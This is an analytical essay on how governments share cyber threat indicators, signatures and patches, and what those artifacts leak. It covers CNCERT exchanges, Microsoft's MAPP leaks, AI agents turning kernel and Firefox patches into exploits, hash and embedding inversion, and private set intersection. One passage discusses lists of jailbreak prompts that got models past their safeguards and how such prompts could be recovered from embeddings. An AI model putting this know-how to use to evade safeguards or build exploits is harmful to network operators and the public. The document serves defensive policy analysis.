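The American and Chinese emergency teams were in working contact before the two presidents made any promises about it. *China joins fight against hacking* (Li, 2013), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that China's national team, CNCERT, received 227 complaints from abroad in the first four months of 2013, 32 of them from the United States. CNCERT claimed to have sent feedback on all the American cases and to have handled them promptly, except for a group of reports about attempted attacks from network addresses, which it thought lacked sufficient proof. The security professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem with unexplained alerts.

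Li also describes an exchange between China and South Korea. In March 2013 an attack paralyzed the networks of South Korean banks and media companies, and South Korean officials suspected Chinese hackers. They asked CNCERT for help, and the two sides traced the address connected with the attack. It belonged to a range of Chinese addresses, but a South Korean bank was using it. CNCERT had an obvious interest in publicizing this, and the finding doesn't show who carried out the attack. The exchange does show what a government can gain by sending an indicator to a country it suspects, since sharing one address removed mistaken evidence that could have worsened a dispute.

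During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed to respond promptly to requests for information and assistance about malicious cyber activity. They also agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, as Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues summarize in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. Ministers then met four times in two years to work out the details, and the US Department of Justice published a summary of each meeting.

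| Meeting | What the two sides decided about requests and artifacts | Signs that something was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | Guidelines on what a request for help should contain and how soon to answer it | Network protection experts were due to meet two days later |
| June 2016 | Regular sharing of threat information, including more malware samples and reports analyzing them | The sides had held a joint exercise in April and planned to test a hotline |
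| December 2016 | A proposal to exchange malicious addresses, malware samples and analysis regularly, with feedback on how useful they were | The hotline had opened, and experts had met in China in August |
| October 2017 | A promise to keep up the sharing and the hotline | Both sides hoped for another meeting in 2018 |

These arrangements were more practical than the 2013 agreement with Russia. According to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the ministers agreed on guidelines for what requests should contain, which could have prevented disputes like the one over unproven reports of attacks. According to the department's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the two sides decided to share more malware samples, which suggests that each had already sent some.

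In the most useful proposal, from the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), each side would assess the information it received and tell the other how useful it had been. Such feedback between rivals would have been unusually valuable evidence, since even the reviews of Automated Indicator Sharing did not measure how many attacks it stopped. Neither government seems to have published any, and there is no public case of a shared sample protecting a Chinese or American network. The December 2016 summary is also tentative, since the parties only "propose" to exchange addresses and "seek" to assess them.

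The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) lists cyber security as one of four topics at the October 2017 talks, along with fugitives, narcotics and the return of people under deportation orders. The ministers repeated the 2015 commitments but added nothing specific about addresses or samples. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). His complaint was about commercial espionage, not about ignored requests for information or bad indicators, so it reveals little about how well the exchange of artifacts had worked.

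From the start, in December 2015, the Chinese delegation included the Ministry of State Security and the American one included members of the intelligence community, so neither side could assume that a malware sample would stay with the people who defend networks. This matters less for criminals' malware than for a government's own. The ministers did concentrate on crimes that both governments wanted to stop, such as email fraud and the online distribution of child pornography, and the hospital attackers' crimes would have fitted among them.

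### Publishing instead of exchanging

A government can also publish artifacts, which requires no channel to a rival. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, has uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a public antivirus-scanning service. Its Cyber National Mission Force said it was sharing malware with security specialists worldwide "to help prevent harm by malicious cyber actors."

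The force's first uploads belonged to a family of malicious programs called LoJax, SecurityWeek reported. Researchers had recently seen LoJax in attacks apparently carried out by APT28, or Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russia. The two files seemed to be new and related to a program that the security company ESET had already analyzed. That program hides in the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Cyber Command announced each upload on a Twitter account that had a little over 3,000 followers at the time of the report.

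Later uploads came with very little explanation. When Cyber Command released 11 more samples, CISA published a short notice, *U.S. Cyber Command Shares 11 New Malware Samples* (2019), encouraging administrators to look at the files and at its general advice on malware. The notice did not state who had written the programs, where Cyber Command had found them or whom the attackers had used them against. CISA's *U.S. Cyber Command Shares Seven New Malware Samples* (2019) followed in November with almost the same wording.

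Publishing avoids several problems of the Russian and Chinese arrangements. The sender doesn't need the receiver's agreement, and a receiver can test the file without trusting the sender or revealing its interest. A scanner that recognizes the uploaded program can help a hospital in a country hostile to the United States just as it can help an American one. However, there is no public evidence of how many attacks the uploads prevented or whether defenders in rival countries used them.

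The attackers also see the warning, so they learn that Cyber Command has their program. If they used that exact version against only one target, they can guess where Cyber Command got it. They can then change the program. On the day A published the scripts from the hospital attacks, every hospital in B could search for them, but the criminals would also start rewriting them.

### Did the artifacts fail, or the politics?

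Receivers did complain about the information they got. Khramov called the October 2016 message vague, Moscow first replied by asking for more information, and CNCERT set aside reports it considered unproven. But a government that has no intention of acting can make the same complaints as one that needs more detail. The election correspondence is a rough test of which was true, because the United States later sent more detail. By Khramov's account, Russia then had specific addresses and evidence, yet according to the Senate committee it still denied any connection with the activity. More or better artifacts would probably not have changed that, since the dispute was about Russia's own conduct. If Khramov is right that Washington never followed up, the more likely cause was still politics, but on the American side.

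CNCERT's complaint deserves more weight. CNCERT says it handled most American cases promptly and objected to only one kind, so the reports of that kind may well have been flawed. A sender could easily fix this by attaching the records that show an address in use.

Politics also seems to have shortened the exchanges. American and Chinese experts spent a year agreeing on procedures, but within another year the ministers were only repeating old promises. Trump's plan for consultations with Russia lasted two days. None of the officials involved blamed inaccurate indicators for these setbacks. That is only weak evidence that the indicators were good, because so little is public about what the governments sent.

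Washington sent Moscow addresses because it thought Russia was behind the attacks, and much of the traffic with Beijing consisted of requests to investigate something on Chinese territory. In the hospital case, B is the next victim, and it would search its hospitals' records for its own benefit even if it disliked A. The precedents may therefore understate how readily a rival would use a warning, but they are a better guide to how B might misread one. If A had spent years using the same line to accuse B of hacking, B's officials could easily take a list of hostile addresses as another accusation, especially if some of the servers were in B. A could reduce that risk by stating at the top of the message that it blames a criminal group and expects the group to target hospitals in B next.

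## How much do signatures and patches reveal?

Even if B reads a warning exactly as A intends, B's engineers can work out some of what A left out from the artifacts in it. Leakage is whatever B, or anyone else who gets a copy, can infer about the withheld mechanism, A's capabilities or A's sources. Signatures and patches usually leak more about the mechanism than addresses do.

### A signature as a set of inputs

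Suppose the hospital software in the invented case accepts appointment requests over the internet. Its programmers reserved memory for a 40-character surname but forgot to make the program check the length. A longer surname spills into neighboring memory, where carefully chosen characters can give an attacker control of the machine. The form accepts surnames of up to 100 characters, so requests with surnames of 41 to 100 characters are dangerous. The criminals' requests also carry an attachment called referral_q7.pdf, which plays no part in the attack.

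A signature also defines a set of requests, S, that it blocks. Let U be the set of dangerous requests. Attacks in U but not in S get through, and requests in S but not in U are innocent ones that the hospital blocks by mistake. A could send B any of these rules.

| Rule | Attacks it misses | Innocent requests it refuses | What a reader learns about the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse surnames longer than 40 characters | None | None | Where it is and the exact length that triggers it |
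| Refuse attachments called referral_q7.pdf | Any with a renamed attachment | Almost none | Nothing |
| Refuse surnames longer than 25 characters | None | Patients whose surnames have 26 to 40 characters | That long surnames are dangerous |
| Refuse all appointment requests from the internet | None | All of them | That the danger arrives in appointment requests |

With the 40-character limit, S and U are identical. The criminals can rename the attachment, rewrite their scripts and change servers, and the rule will still stop them, because exploiting the flaw requires a surname of at least 41 characters. For the same reason, anyone who reads the rule can trigger the flaw on the first attempt. The rule about the attachment reveals nothing about the flaw, but it stops working as soon as the criminals rename the attachment.

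A rule can keep working without being exact if the hospital accepts that it will also refuse some legitimate requests. The 25-character limit stops every attack but hides very little, because a curious reader would try 100 characters. Refusing all requests from the internet hides more, because the reader learns only which part of the software to examine and still has to find the flaw. Patients would have to telephone instead, which a hospital can tolerate for a few days but not for a year.

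*Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) formalizes this picture. It defines a flaw by the set of all inputs that make a program do something unsafe. A perfect signature is a test that matches exactly those inputs without running the program itself. In general, only an unrestricted computer program can be such a test, and it may never finish. The simple patterns that security equipment can check quickly have to miss some attacks or block some innocent inputs, and the team chose to accept misses. The surname flaw is simple enough for an exact one-line rule, but for a more complicated flaw, A's signature would probably be a partial description, which would also limit what B could learn from it.

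Some rules describe no particular flaw. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) contrasts two kinds of rule for protecting websites. General collections, such as the OWASP Core Rule Set, look for broad classes of attack. The paper's own tool, Encore, turns a published demonstration of an attack into rules for one disclosed flaw, and each alert includes that flaw's catalogue number. A could recommend general rules to B without leaking anything, but B can already get them. Encore's rules leak nothing either, because the demonstration was already public. A's difficulty arises only with a flaw that few people know about.

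### The protected filters of 2007

Companies that sell intrusion-prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and block attacks, have faced the same difficulty. Some buy details of undisclosed flaws from independent researchers and ship filters for those flaws before the software's maker has a patch. TippingPoint, then part of 3Com, did this through its Zero Day Initiative and encrypted the filters it shipped.

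Graham and Maynor (2007), in *A Simpler Way of Finding 0day*, showed that a customer could read the encrypted filters. The equipment has to decrypt the filters to use them, and the two researchers, who ran Errata Security, recovered the readable text from a TippingPoint device. For three flaws they picked from the program's advisories, TippingPoint shipped filters between just under four months and more than nine months before the software makers released patches, by the dates they give.

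One of the filters covered a flaw in Apple's QuickTime media player. A contestant at a security conference in April 2007 had used the flaw, then undisclosed, to break into a fully patched Apple laptop, and TippingPoint added the filter afterward. Graham and Maynor typed two terms from the filter into a search engine and found public documentation for the faulty part of QuickTime. A number in the filter was a strong hint about what kind of input would break that part.

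This filter was also a poor defense. Changing one character of the original attack got past it, and the researchers thought it would flag many harmless QuickTime files. In the table's terms, TippingPoint had written a rule about an incidental detail of one attack, like the attachment rule, but this detail pointed directly to the flaw. A short-lived rule can therefore still reveal the flaw, so A would have to check that the trace it uses has no connection with it.

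Graham and Maynor found evidence of the trade-off in other companies' products. McAfee's IntruVert system modeled network traffic in more detail than simple pattern matching does, which made its detection more accurate but also gave a reader more accurate instructions for building the attack. By contrast, antivirus companies barely protected their signature files, but the researchers found nothing useful to do with them, because the patterns only identify particular malicious programs.

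Both men disclosed that they had previously worked for a competitor of TippingPoint, and conference audiences reward dramatic breaks, so they may have had reason to exaggerate. But their account is detailed enough that TippingPoint could have refuted it if it were wrong. In Errata Security's *ICYMI* (2012), Graham adds that reverse engineering signatures is "a little harder than you might think". He also raises the possibility that attackers reading TippingPoint's filters were behind some then-recent attacks on Java and Internet Explorer, but only as an alternative to another blogger's theory that the Zero Day Initiative was selling the flaws.

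### From patch to attack

A patch repairs a flaw, so the difference between the old program and the new one shows roughly where the flaw was. In the hospital example, the patch adds a check that refuses surnames over 40 characters. Any surname that fails the check is likely to break the old program.

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated this reasoning for five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for each, meaning an input that takes advantage of the flaw. The quickest successful method took between 28 seconds and just over six minutes per program, including the time to compare the two versions. The team knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws. They concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has a patch also has an exploit. At the time, about 80% of the computers that used Windows Update checked for a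 new patch within 24 hours, so the first people to receive one could attack many computers that did not yet have it.

Errata Security's response, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), called the paper overstated because its "exploits" were not working attacks and the method automated only one of many steps. The objection is partly right. By the team's definition, an exploit only has to make the program do something unsafe. The method also covers only flaws that programmers fix by adding a check, so it would fail if the hospital software's programmers had instead made room for 100 characters. But the team did read protected files through one flaw, freeze a computer through another, and take control of the other three programs after repeated attempts.

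AI systems have since automated much more of the work. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers and phones. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max and had no internet access. For 56 of the flaws, it wrote a program that crashed the unpatched kernel, at an average of 12 minutes and $2.49 per success. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64. The agent succeeded on 52% of flaws patched after the model's training data ended and 59% of earlier ones. That difference was not statistically significant, so memorized exploits probably explain little of the result.

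The experiment also comes close to measuring what a sender gains by withholding an explanation. Linux programmers attach a written message to each patch, and some messages describe the flaw. When Pu and colleagues removed the messages, the agent's success rate fell from 56% to 39%, a loss of about three in ten successes. The loss came entirely from patches whose messages had indicated there was a flaw. For the other 13 patches, the success rate was 46% with or without the messages.

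Some patches were poor guides. The team examined 13 flaws that the agent never triggered and found that it had misunderstood the cause of eight. One patch changed the code for a certain type of data, and the agent kept trying to corrupt that type, but the real attack corrupted a related type that neither the patch nor its message mentioned. The agent also struggled with flaws that depend on two operations happening at almost the same moment, triggering 29% of them compared with 64% of the others. This could somewhat reassure A if the flaw it wanted to repair were of that kind.

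A crash does not by itself give an attacker control of a machine. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) describe a test at Anthropic of whether Claude models could turn patches into working exploits. They turned off the models' safeguards and gave them 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, produced crashes for 14 of the patches and working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and the median wait for these 18 was 19 days.

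Microsoft does not publish its source code, which makes the comparison harder. For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the models had only the compiled programs, material derived from them and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview still used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows and eight to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model the team tested produced a complete Windows exploit.

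These are a company's tests of its own products, and the Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript component. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. But older attacks were much slower. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. A would be prudent to assume that B's specialists will understand many flaws within a day of receiving the patch, and that other people will too if the patch gets out.

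In the hospital case, the criminals already know the surname flaw, so A loses nothing by letting them see the patch. The danger is that anyone else, including other criminals and B's intelligence services, could use the flaw against hospitals in A that have not yet installed the patch.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has sent security companies, some of them Chinese, detection material before Microsoft releases a patch. When it announced the program on August 5 of that year, Microsoft (2008) explained that attackers were publishing exploits sometimes within hours of an update. With advance notice, a security company could have a signature ready for customers who were slow to install the patch.

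Microsoft says partners receive technical details, supporting files and occasionally tools that demonstrate the attack. In return, they must build signatures and send back data on the threats they see. The basic tier gets its material 24 hours before the monthly release, and a more trusted tier gets it five days before.

The first known leak came in March 2012. Microsoft had just patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, when code exploiting it appeared in public. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what it had sent to partners under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Suspicion had also fallen on Auriemma, the researcher who reported the flaw, and on the Zero Day Initiative, to which he had given his work. Both denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reports that the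 code contained markers used by Microsoft's own security team, which pointed to the partner program.

In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) named the source of the leak as Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of network security equipment. Microsoft expelled the company for breaching its agreement and tightened its controls. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* notes that Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the leak or what exactly DPTech had done. The public therefore cannot check Microsoft's finding or tell whether DPTech leaked the material deliberately.

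The leak started an argument about whether the program did any good. Errata Security (2012) claimed that partners wrote signatures to catch the demonstration code instead of the flaw, so the signatures would miss attacks by real criminals. If so, Microsoft was giving away the equivalent of the 40-character rule while its customers were getting the equivalent of the rule about the attachment. Softpedia's *Microsoft Blames MAPP Partner for Data Leak Plans Better Control of Information* quotes a Microsoft manager as saying that technical details helped partners write more accurate signatures in less time. Both could be right, since details make an accurate signature possible but a hurried company may still write a careless one. Counting how many later attacks the partners' signatures caught would settle the question.

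The evidence for later leaks is weaker. TecnetOne's *Microsoft Tightens Security After SharePoint Attacks Linked to China* mentions a suspicion that information from the program reached the people who attacked Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021. There is much more evidence of a leak in 2025. At a hacking contest in Berlin that May, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on July 7, hours after some partners had received details of the flaw, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft released its first patches the next day.

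TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches* reports that the breaches affected more than 400 organizations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups that it linked to China, and China denied involvement. According to a timeline in Breached Company's *The SharePoint Hack That Changed Global Cybersecurity*, Microsoft admitted on July 19 that the patches were incomplete and released full ones two days later.

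The first attacks came before the patch, so the attackers cannot have derived them from it. That leaves a leak from the program, a leak from someone else who knew about the contest entry, or independent discovery. The timing fits a leak from the program best, but it doesn't identify the company responsible. Attacks later in July are harder to interpret, because by then anyone could have studied the incomplete patches.

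Microsoft restricted its early-warning program without publicly blaming any partner. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported on August 20 that the change took effect in July for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments, which would include China. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*, they would now get "a more general written description" when the patch came out, instead of demonstration code. The word "Severs" in the title of *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, is therefore somewhat too strong. Microsoft now also excludes companies with mandatory disclosure obligations from the program's advanced tiers.

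Microsoft did nearly the opposite of sending an artifact without an explanation. It kept sending a vague explanation but withheld the working code, which was the most useful part both for testing a signature and for planning an attack. The companies also lost the head start that the program was meant to give them.

Microsoft had more leverage over its partners than A would have over B. It could expel a company that broke a contract and exclude companies whose governments might demand the material. A would be sending its warning directly to B's government.

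### If the patch is public anyway

For many ordinary software flaws, though, a private warning reveals almost nothing that the patch doesn't, provided the warning does not arrive before the patch. A has to publish the patch anyway because its own hospitals need it, and B can download and study it.

If a warning arrives *d* days before the patch and a recipient needs *t* days to turn it into an attack, the recipient has *d* − *t* days to attack before any target can get the patch. If *t* is longer than *d*, nobody can use the warning to attack before the patch exists. When most attackers needed weeks to work from a bare description, five days' notice was fairly safe. If an AI system needs only an hour, targets are exposed for almost all of the five days. Demonstration code has the same effect, because it makes *t* short even for an unskilled recipient.

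As a remedy, Brumley and colleagues proposed that a software company could distribute a patch in encrypted form, then release the short key to everyone at once. A could do the same with B, whose hospitals would have the file ready and could install it at the same time as A's. Machines that were offline when the key came out would still be patched late. Delaying the key also does harm if attackers are already using the flaw, as they are in the hospital case, so A would do better there to publish the patch immediately.

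Microsoft releases patches in monthly batches, so even at the moment of publication, A would be telling B which of the patched flaws criminals are using against hospitals. This hint used to be valuable to an attacker with only a few skilled engineers. It is worth less now because Pu and colleagues' agent cost an average of about $4 per patch, including failures, and could try 100 patches for about $400. Defenders gain more from the hint. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to attract exploits, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of them. A hospital that used those ratings to decide what to repair first could easily leave the machines most at risk until last.

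Publishing the patch also removes most of the reason to keep signatures vague. Once anyone can find the 40-character check in the repaired software, A loses little by sending B the exact rule. The rule would most help hospitals that can't patch quickly, because medical devices often have fixed maintenance periods or software that only the manufacturer can change. Before the patch is ready, A could recommend that hospitals refuse all appointment requests from the internet, a crude measure that protects them without showing anyone how to attack them.

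The reply fails when there is no public patch. The AI company can repair its storage fault on its own servers, where nobody outside sees the repair, so B would learn something new from an exact rule or a patch for its AI companies. The same is true of training changes that make the model harder to misuse.

### Sensors, sources and victims

Artifacts can also reveal how the sender found them. Public examples are scarce, perhaps because neither the sender nor the attacker wants to discuss such cases. The leaked Microsoft code is a mild example, since its markers showed where it had come from.

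In the hospital case, suppose the criminals used 12 servers, each to attack a different hospital in A. A sends B the addresses of seven servers, and the list reaches the criminals. They now know which seven hospitals noticed the intrusion. If they had used every server against every hospital, they would have learned far less from the same list. A could leave out any address that only one hospital could have reported. Here that would remove every address, so A would have to decide whether protecting B's hospitals was worth revealing which of its own had noticed the intrusion.

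Secret sources are at greater risk than hospitals. If A lists an address that appears only in the criminals' private messages, they will realize that someone is reading those messages. Listing the accounts that paid for the servers similarly suggests that a cloud company or a payment service is helping A. Even the dates that make an entry credible can help the criminals identify the captured machine, so A might give only the month.

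B's government would learn other things from the same list. A signature for the hospital software shows which product hospitals in A use. The hash of the stolen weights confirms that a leading company in A has lost control of its best model. The date of the warning helps B estimate how long A takes to detect an attack.

The signature for the model's scripts carries a less obvious risk. It flags an odd comment line that the model tends to write, and the original model at the company may well write the same line. If A's own intelligence services use that original model, B could run the signature over its networks and find their scripts along with the criminals'. A would want to check for this before sending the signature, and if A withheld it, A could not explain why to B.

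Hashing the entries before sending them can hide some of them from the people who handle the list, but it doesn't hide how many there are or when they arrived.

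## Can hashing hide what is on a shared list?

A could send B hashes of the hostile addresses instead of the addresses. B could still recognize any address that appeared in its own records, but a technician who opened the list would see only meaningless strings. How well this hides the rest of the list depends mainly on how many possible entries someone would have to try.

### Matching and guessing

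To use a hashed list, A and B agree on a public hash function. A runs each hostile address through it and sends B the results. B runs every address in its traffic records through the same function and looks for matches on A's list. Two different addresses practically never share a hash, so B can tell from a match which of its addresses A meant. B can also block attacks by checking the hash of each new connection's address against the list before accepting the connection.

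But B can also hash addresses that are not in its records. An IPv4 address, the most common kind of internet address, has 32 binary digits, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. At a billion guesses a second, B could hash them all in about four seconds and read every entry on the list.

| Entry | Possible values | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
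| IPv4 address | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number used to open an account | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| Username of eight lowercase letters | 209 billion | 3.5 minutes |
| Stretch of 30 letters of DNA | 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |
| One-gigabyte file of model weights | A number with 2.4 billion digits | Never |

These times apply if every value is equally likely. Real guessers start with likely values, such as addresses at hosting companies that criminals favor or usernames from earlier leaks. The weights are safe because nobody could guess the right billion bytes.

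A could choose a deliberately slow hash function, as websites do for passwords. If one hash takes a tenth of a second, trying every address would take one processor almost 14 years, or a thousand processors five days. But B has to use the same slow function on its own records. If its hospitals have been in contact with 10 million different addresses, that takes one processor about 12 days. Whatever the function's speed, recovering the whole list takes only 430 times as much computing as checking those records against it, which a government can easily manage.

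If the criminals get the hashed list, they can hash the addresses of their own 12 servers and see which seven A has found, without having to guess any addresses.

### Hashes that survive small changes

A cryptographic hash gives no sign that a guess is almost right, but a similarity hash does, because it has to match altered copies. Against a similarity hash, a guesser can start with a poor guess and keep whichever changes bring its hash closer to the target.

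The best-studied examples are perceptual hashes, which online services use to recognize known images of sexual abuse even after someone has cropped or recompressed them. According to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Microsoft claimed that nobody could reconstruct an image from its PhotoDNA hash, until a blog post suggested that the hashes might contain enough information to do so.

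Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested whether images can be reconstructed from their hashes. They tested PhotoDNA and three other perceptual hashes, including Apple's NeuralHash and Facebook's PDQ. They trained an image-generating network on 1,000 celebrity portraits, each paired with its hash, and then gave it hashes of other portraits. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015. The reconstructions were not exact, but they showed hair color and length, face shape and some of the background. The team judged subjectively that PhotoDNA, which has the longest hashes of the four, gave the best results.

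The network was trained only on portraits, so some of the realism may have come from what it had learned about faces in general rather than from the hashes. Someone with hashes of unknown, varied pictures would probably recover less. In two studies, researchers could tell from a NeuralHash hash what sort of object an image showed, but another study found that PhotoDNA hashes resisted this kind of classification. Even so, Hawkes and colleagues advise handling such hashes almost as carefully as the original images. The charity-run service Take It Down, which uses PDQ, had told people reporting images of themselves that nobody could reverse the hashes.

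### Lists of harmful prompts

After an AI incident, A might want to share the prompts that got a model past its safeguards, so that B's AI companies can refuse them. A cryptographic hash of a long prompt would be hard to reverse, but an attacker could avoid a match by adding a comma. To catch reworded versions, A would need something like a hash that gives similar values to prompts with similar meanings.

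Search engines and chatbots use text embeddings to match passages by meaning. An embedding model turns a passage into a sequence of several hundred or more numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar sequences. B's companies could embed each incoming prompt and refuse any whose sequence was too close to that of an entry on A's list.

But Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that text can often be recovered from its embedding. Their program guesses the passage, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target and uses the difference to correct the wording, over as many as 50 rounds. From one model's embeddings, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (tokens are words or pieces of words). For a commercial model from OpenAI, it recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens exactly but only 8% of those averaging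 81. Inexact recovery can still expose private details. From embeddings of hospital notes containing invented patient names, the program recovered only 26% of the notes word for word but 89% of the full names.

Morris's program needs separate training for each embedding model. A later paper, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), describes a method that works on any embedding model without such training and recovers the key meaning of a text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested Morris's original approach on newer commercial models. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short question, and allowed only five rounds of correction. Ignoring capitalization, the program exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from a newer OpenAI model. Inexact recoveries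 of prose were usually still close to the original, but results for short pieces of computer code were much worse.

The health questions may have been easy to recover because many follow a pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes trained each model only once and did not test harmful prompts. Short harmful requests probably follow patterns too, so B could expect to recover a good share of them. A jailbreak that runs to several paragraphs would be harder to recover word for word. B might still learn its general approach, which could be enough for a skilled person to write a new one.

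The attack also requires the ability to embed new guesses, which B needs anyway to use the list. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to each embedding lowered a standard accuracy score for the recovered text by 87%, while search quality fell only 2%. They recommended noise only as a defense against simple attacks, and a program trained on noisy embeddings might do better. A should therefore send embedded prompts only to recipients it would trust with the prompts themselves.

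### Comparing lists without exchanging them

Private set intersection lets two parties learn which entries their lists have in common and almost nothing else. One version uses the fact that raising a number to two powers in turn gives the same result in either order.

Let h(x) be a number computed from address x with a public function. A chooses a secret number *a*, and B chooses a secret number *b*. A sends B h(x)^a for each hostile address x on its list, and B raises each one to the power *b*. B sends A h(y)^b for each address y in its own records, and A raises these to the power *a* and returns them in the same order. B now has h(x)^(ab) for A's addresses and h(y)^(ab) for its own, which are equal only if x and y are the same. At each step, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large number, which makes it infeasible to recover *a* or *b*. B learns which of its addresses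 are on A's list and how long the list is, while A learns only how many addresses B checked.

B can no longer guess alone, because only A can apply the secret number *a*. But B can still add guesses to its own list, and A cannot tell them from real records. If B submitted all 4.3 billion addresses, it would learn the whole list, as before. A can limit how many addresses B may submit. If the limit were 10 million a day, B would need 430 days to try them all. By then most of the servers would probably be out of use, since many threat feeds drop addresses within weeks.

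Limiting the number of queries doesn't stop someone who has only a few guesses to check. The criminals control machines inside B's hospitals, so if one of those hospitals can query the list, they need only 12 queries to find out whether their own servers are on it. A could reduce this risk by letting only B's national response team submit queries, but hospitals would then have to send the team their records.

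The method also makes B dependent on A, because B can compare new records only while A's computers are answering, whereas it could search a plain list at any time. B also cannot inspect entries it hasn't matched. Apple faced a similar objection after it announced in August 2021 that it would use private set intersection to look for known images of child abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud. As Hawkes and colleagues recount, critics feared that Apple or its partner organization could add other images to the hidden list, perhaps under pressure from a government. Apple abandoned the plan and said in August 2023 that it could not have carried out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy.

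If only B learned the matches, it would be better off than an Apple customer. B would see each matching address in its own records and could decide, before blocking it, whether A had a good reason to list it. If A also learned the matches, it could list the addresses of B's ministries and find out which hospitals communicate with them.

### A concealed list of dangerous DNA

SecureDNA is a working system of this kind. It checks orders for custom-made DNA against a hidden list of sequences from dangerous viruses, other microbes and toxins. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to keep both the orders and the list secret. The orders may contain trade secrets, and the list could help someone evade screening or draw attention to newly discovered threats. The team includes researchers at American, European,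 Israeli and Chinese institutions.

The software cuts an order into overlapping stretches, the shortest 30 letters long. The list contains stretches from known hazards and, for some of them, variants that the designers predict would work the same way. The system can therefore catch some altered sequences with exact matches, without using similarity hashes, which leak a lot of information.

Ordinary hashes would not hide these stretches. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^30 possible stretches of 30 letters. A thousand machines, each making a billion guesses a second, could try them all in two weeks. Someone with a collection of virus genomes would need far fewer guesses. Mixing a secret key into the hash doesn't help if both the DNA company and the list's operator know the key, because either could then make the same guesses.

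Baum and colleagues put the key on a separate computer, called a keyserver. The DNA company disguises each stretch of DNA with a random number, so that the keyserver can't read it, and sends it to the keyserver, which applies the key and returns the result. The company then removes the disguise to get the keyed hash, without learning the key. It sends the keyed hash to a database, which holds only the keyed hashes of the hazards and reports whether there is a match. The keyserver limits how many hashes it will compute, so that nobody can try every possibility.

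A corrupt keyserver could still work through the possibilities itself. To prevent this, the designers split the key among several servers, for example five, so that any three must cooperate to use it. The servers also renew their shares of the key regularly, so an intruder would have to break into three of them between renewals.

In a test on 67 million letters of DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China, SecureDNA would have refused 0.41% of the genes. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so hiding the list had not caused random false alarms.

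The protection has weak points outside the mathematics. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in how the system's computers identified one another, though it did not break the cryptography. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used the fault to get around the query limits that keep the list secret. A later version of the software corrected it.

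When Sherman and colleagues reported the problem, the SecureDNA team replied that hiding the list was not very important because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for the few new hazards and for the choice of variants. Sherman and colleagues still considered hiding the list important, and pointed out that if it weren't, a much simpler system would do. A could likewise send most of the criminals' addresses openly and conceal only the few that would expose a secret source.

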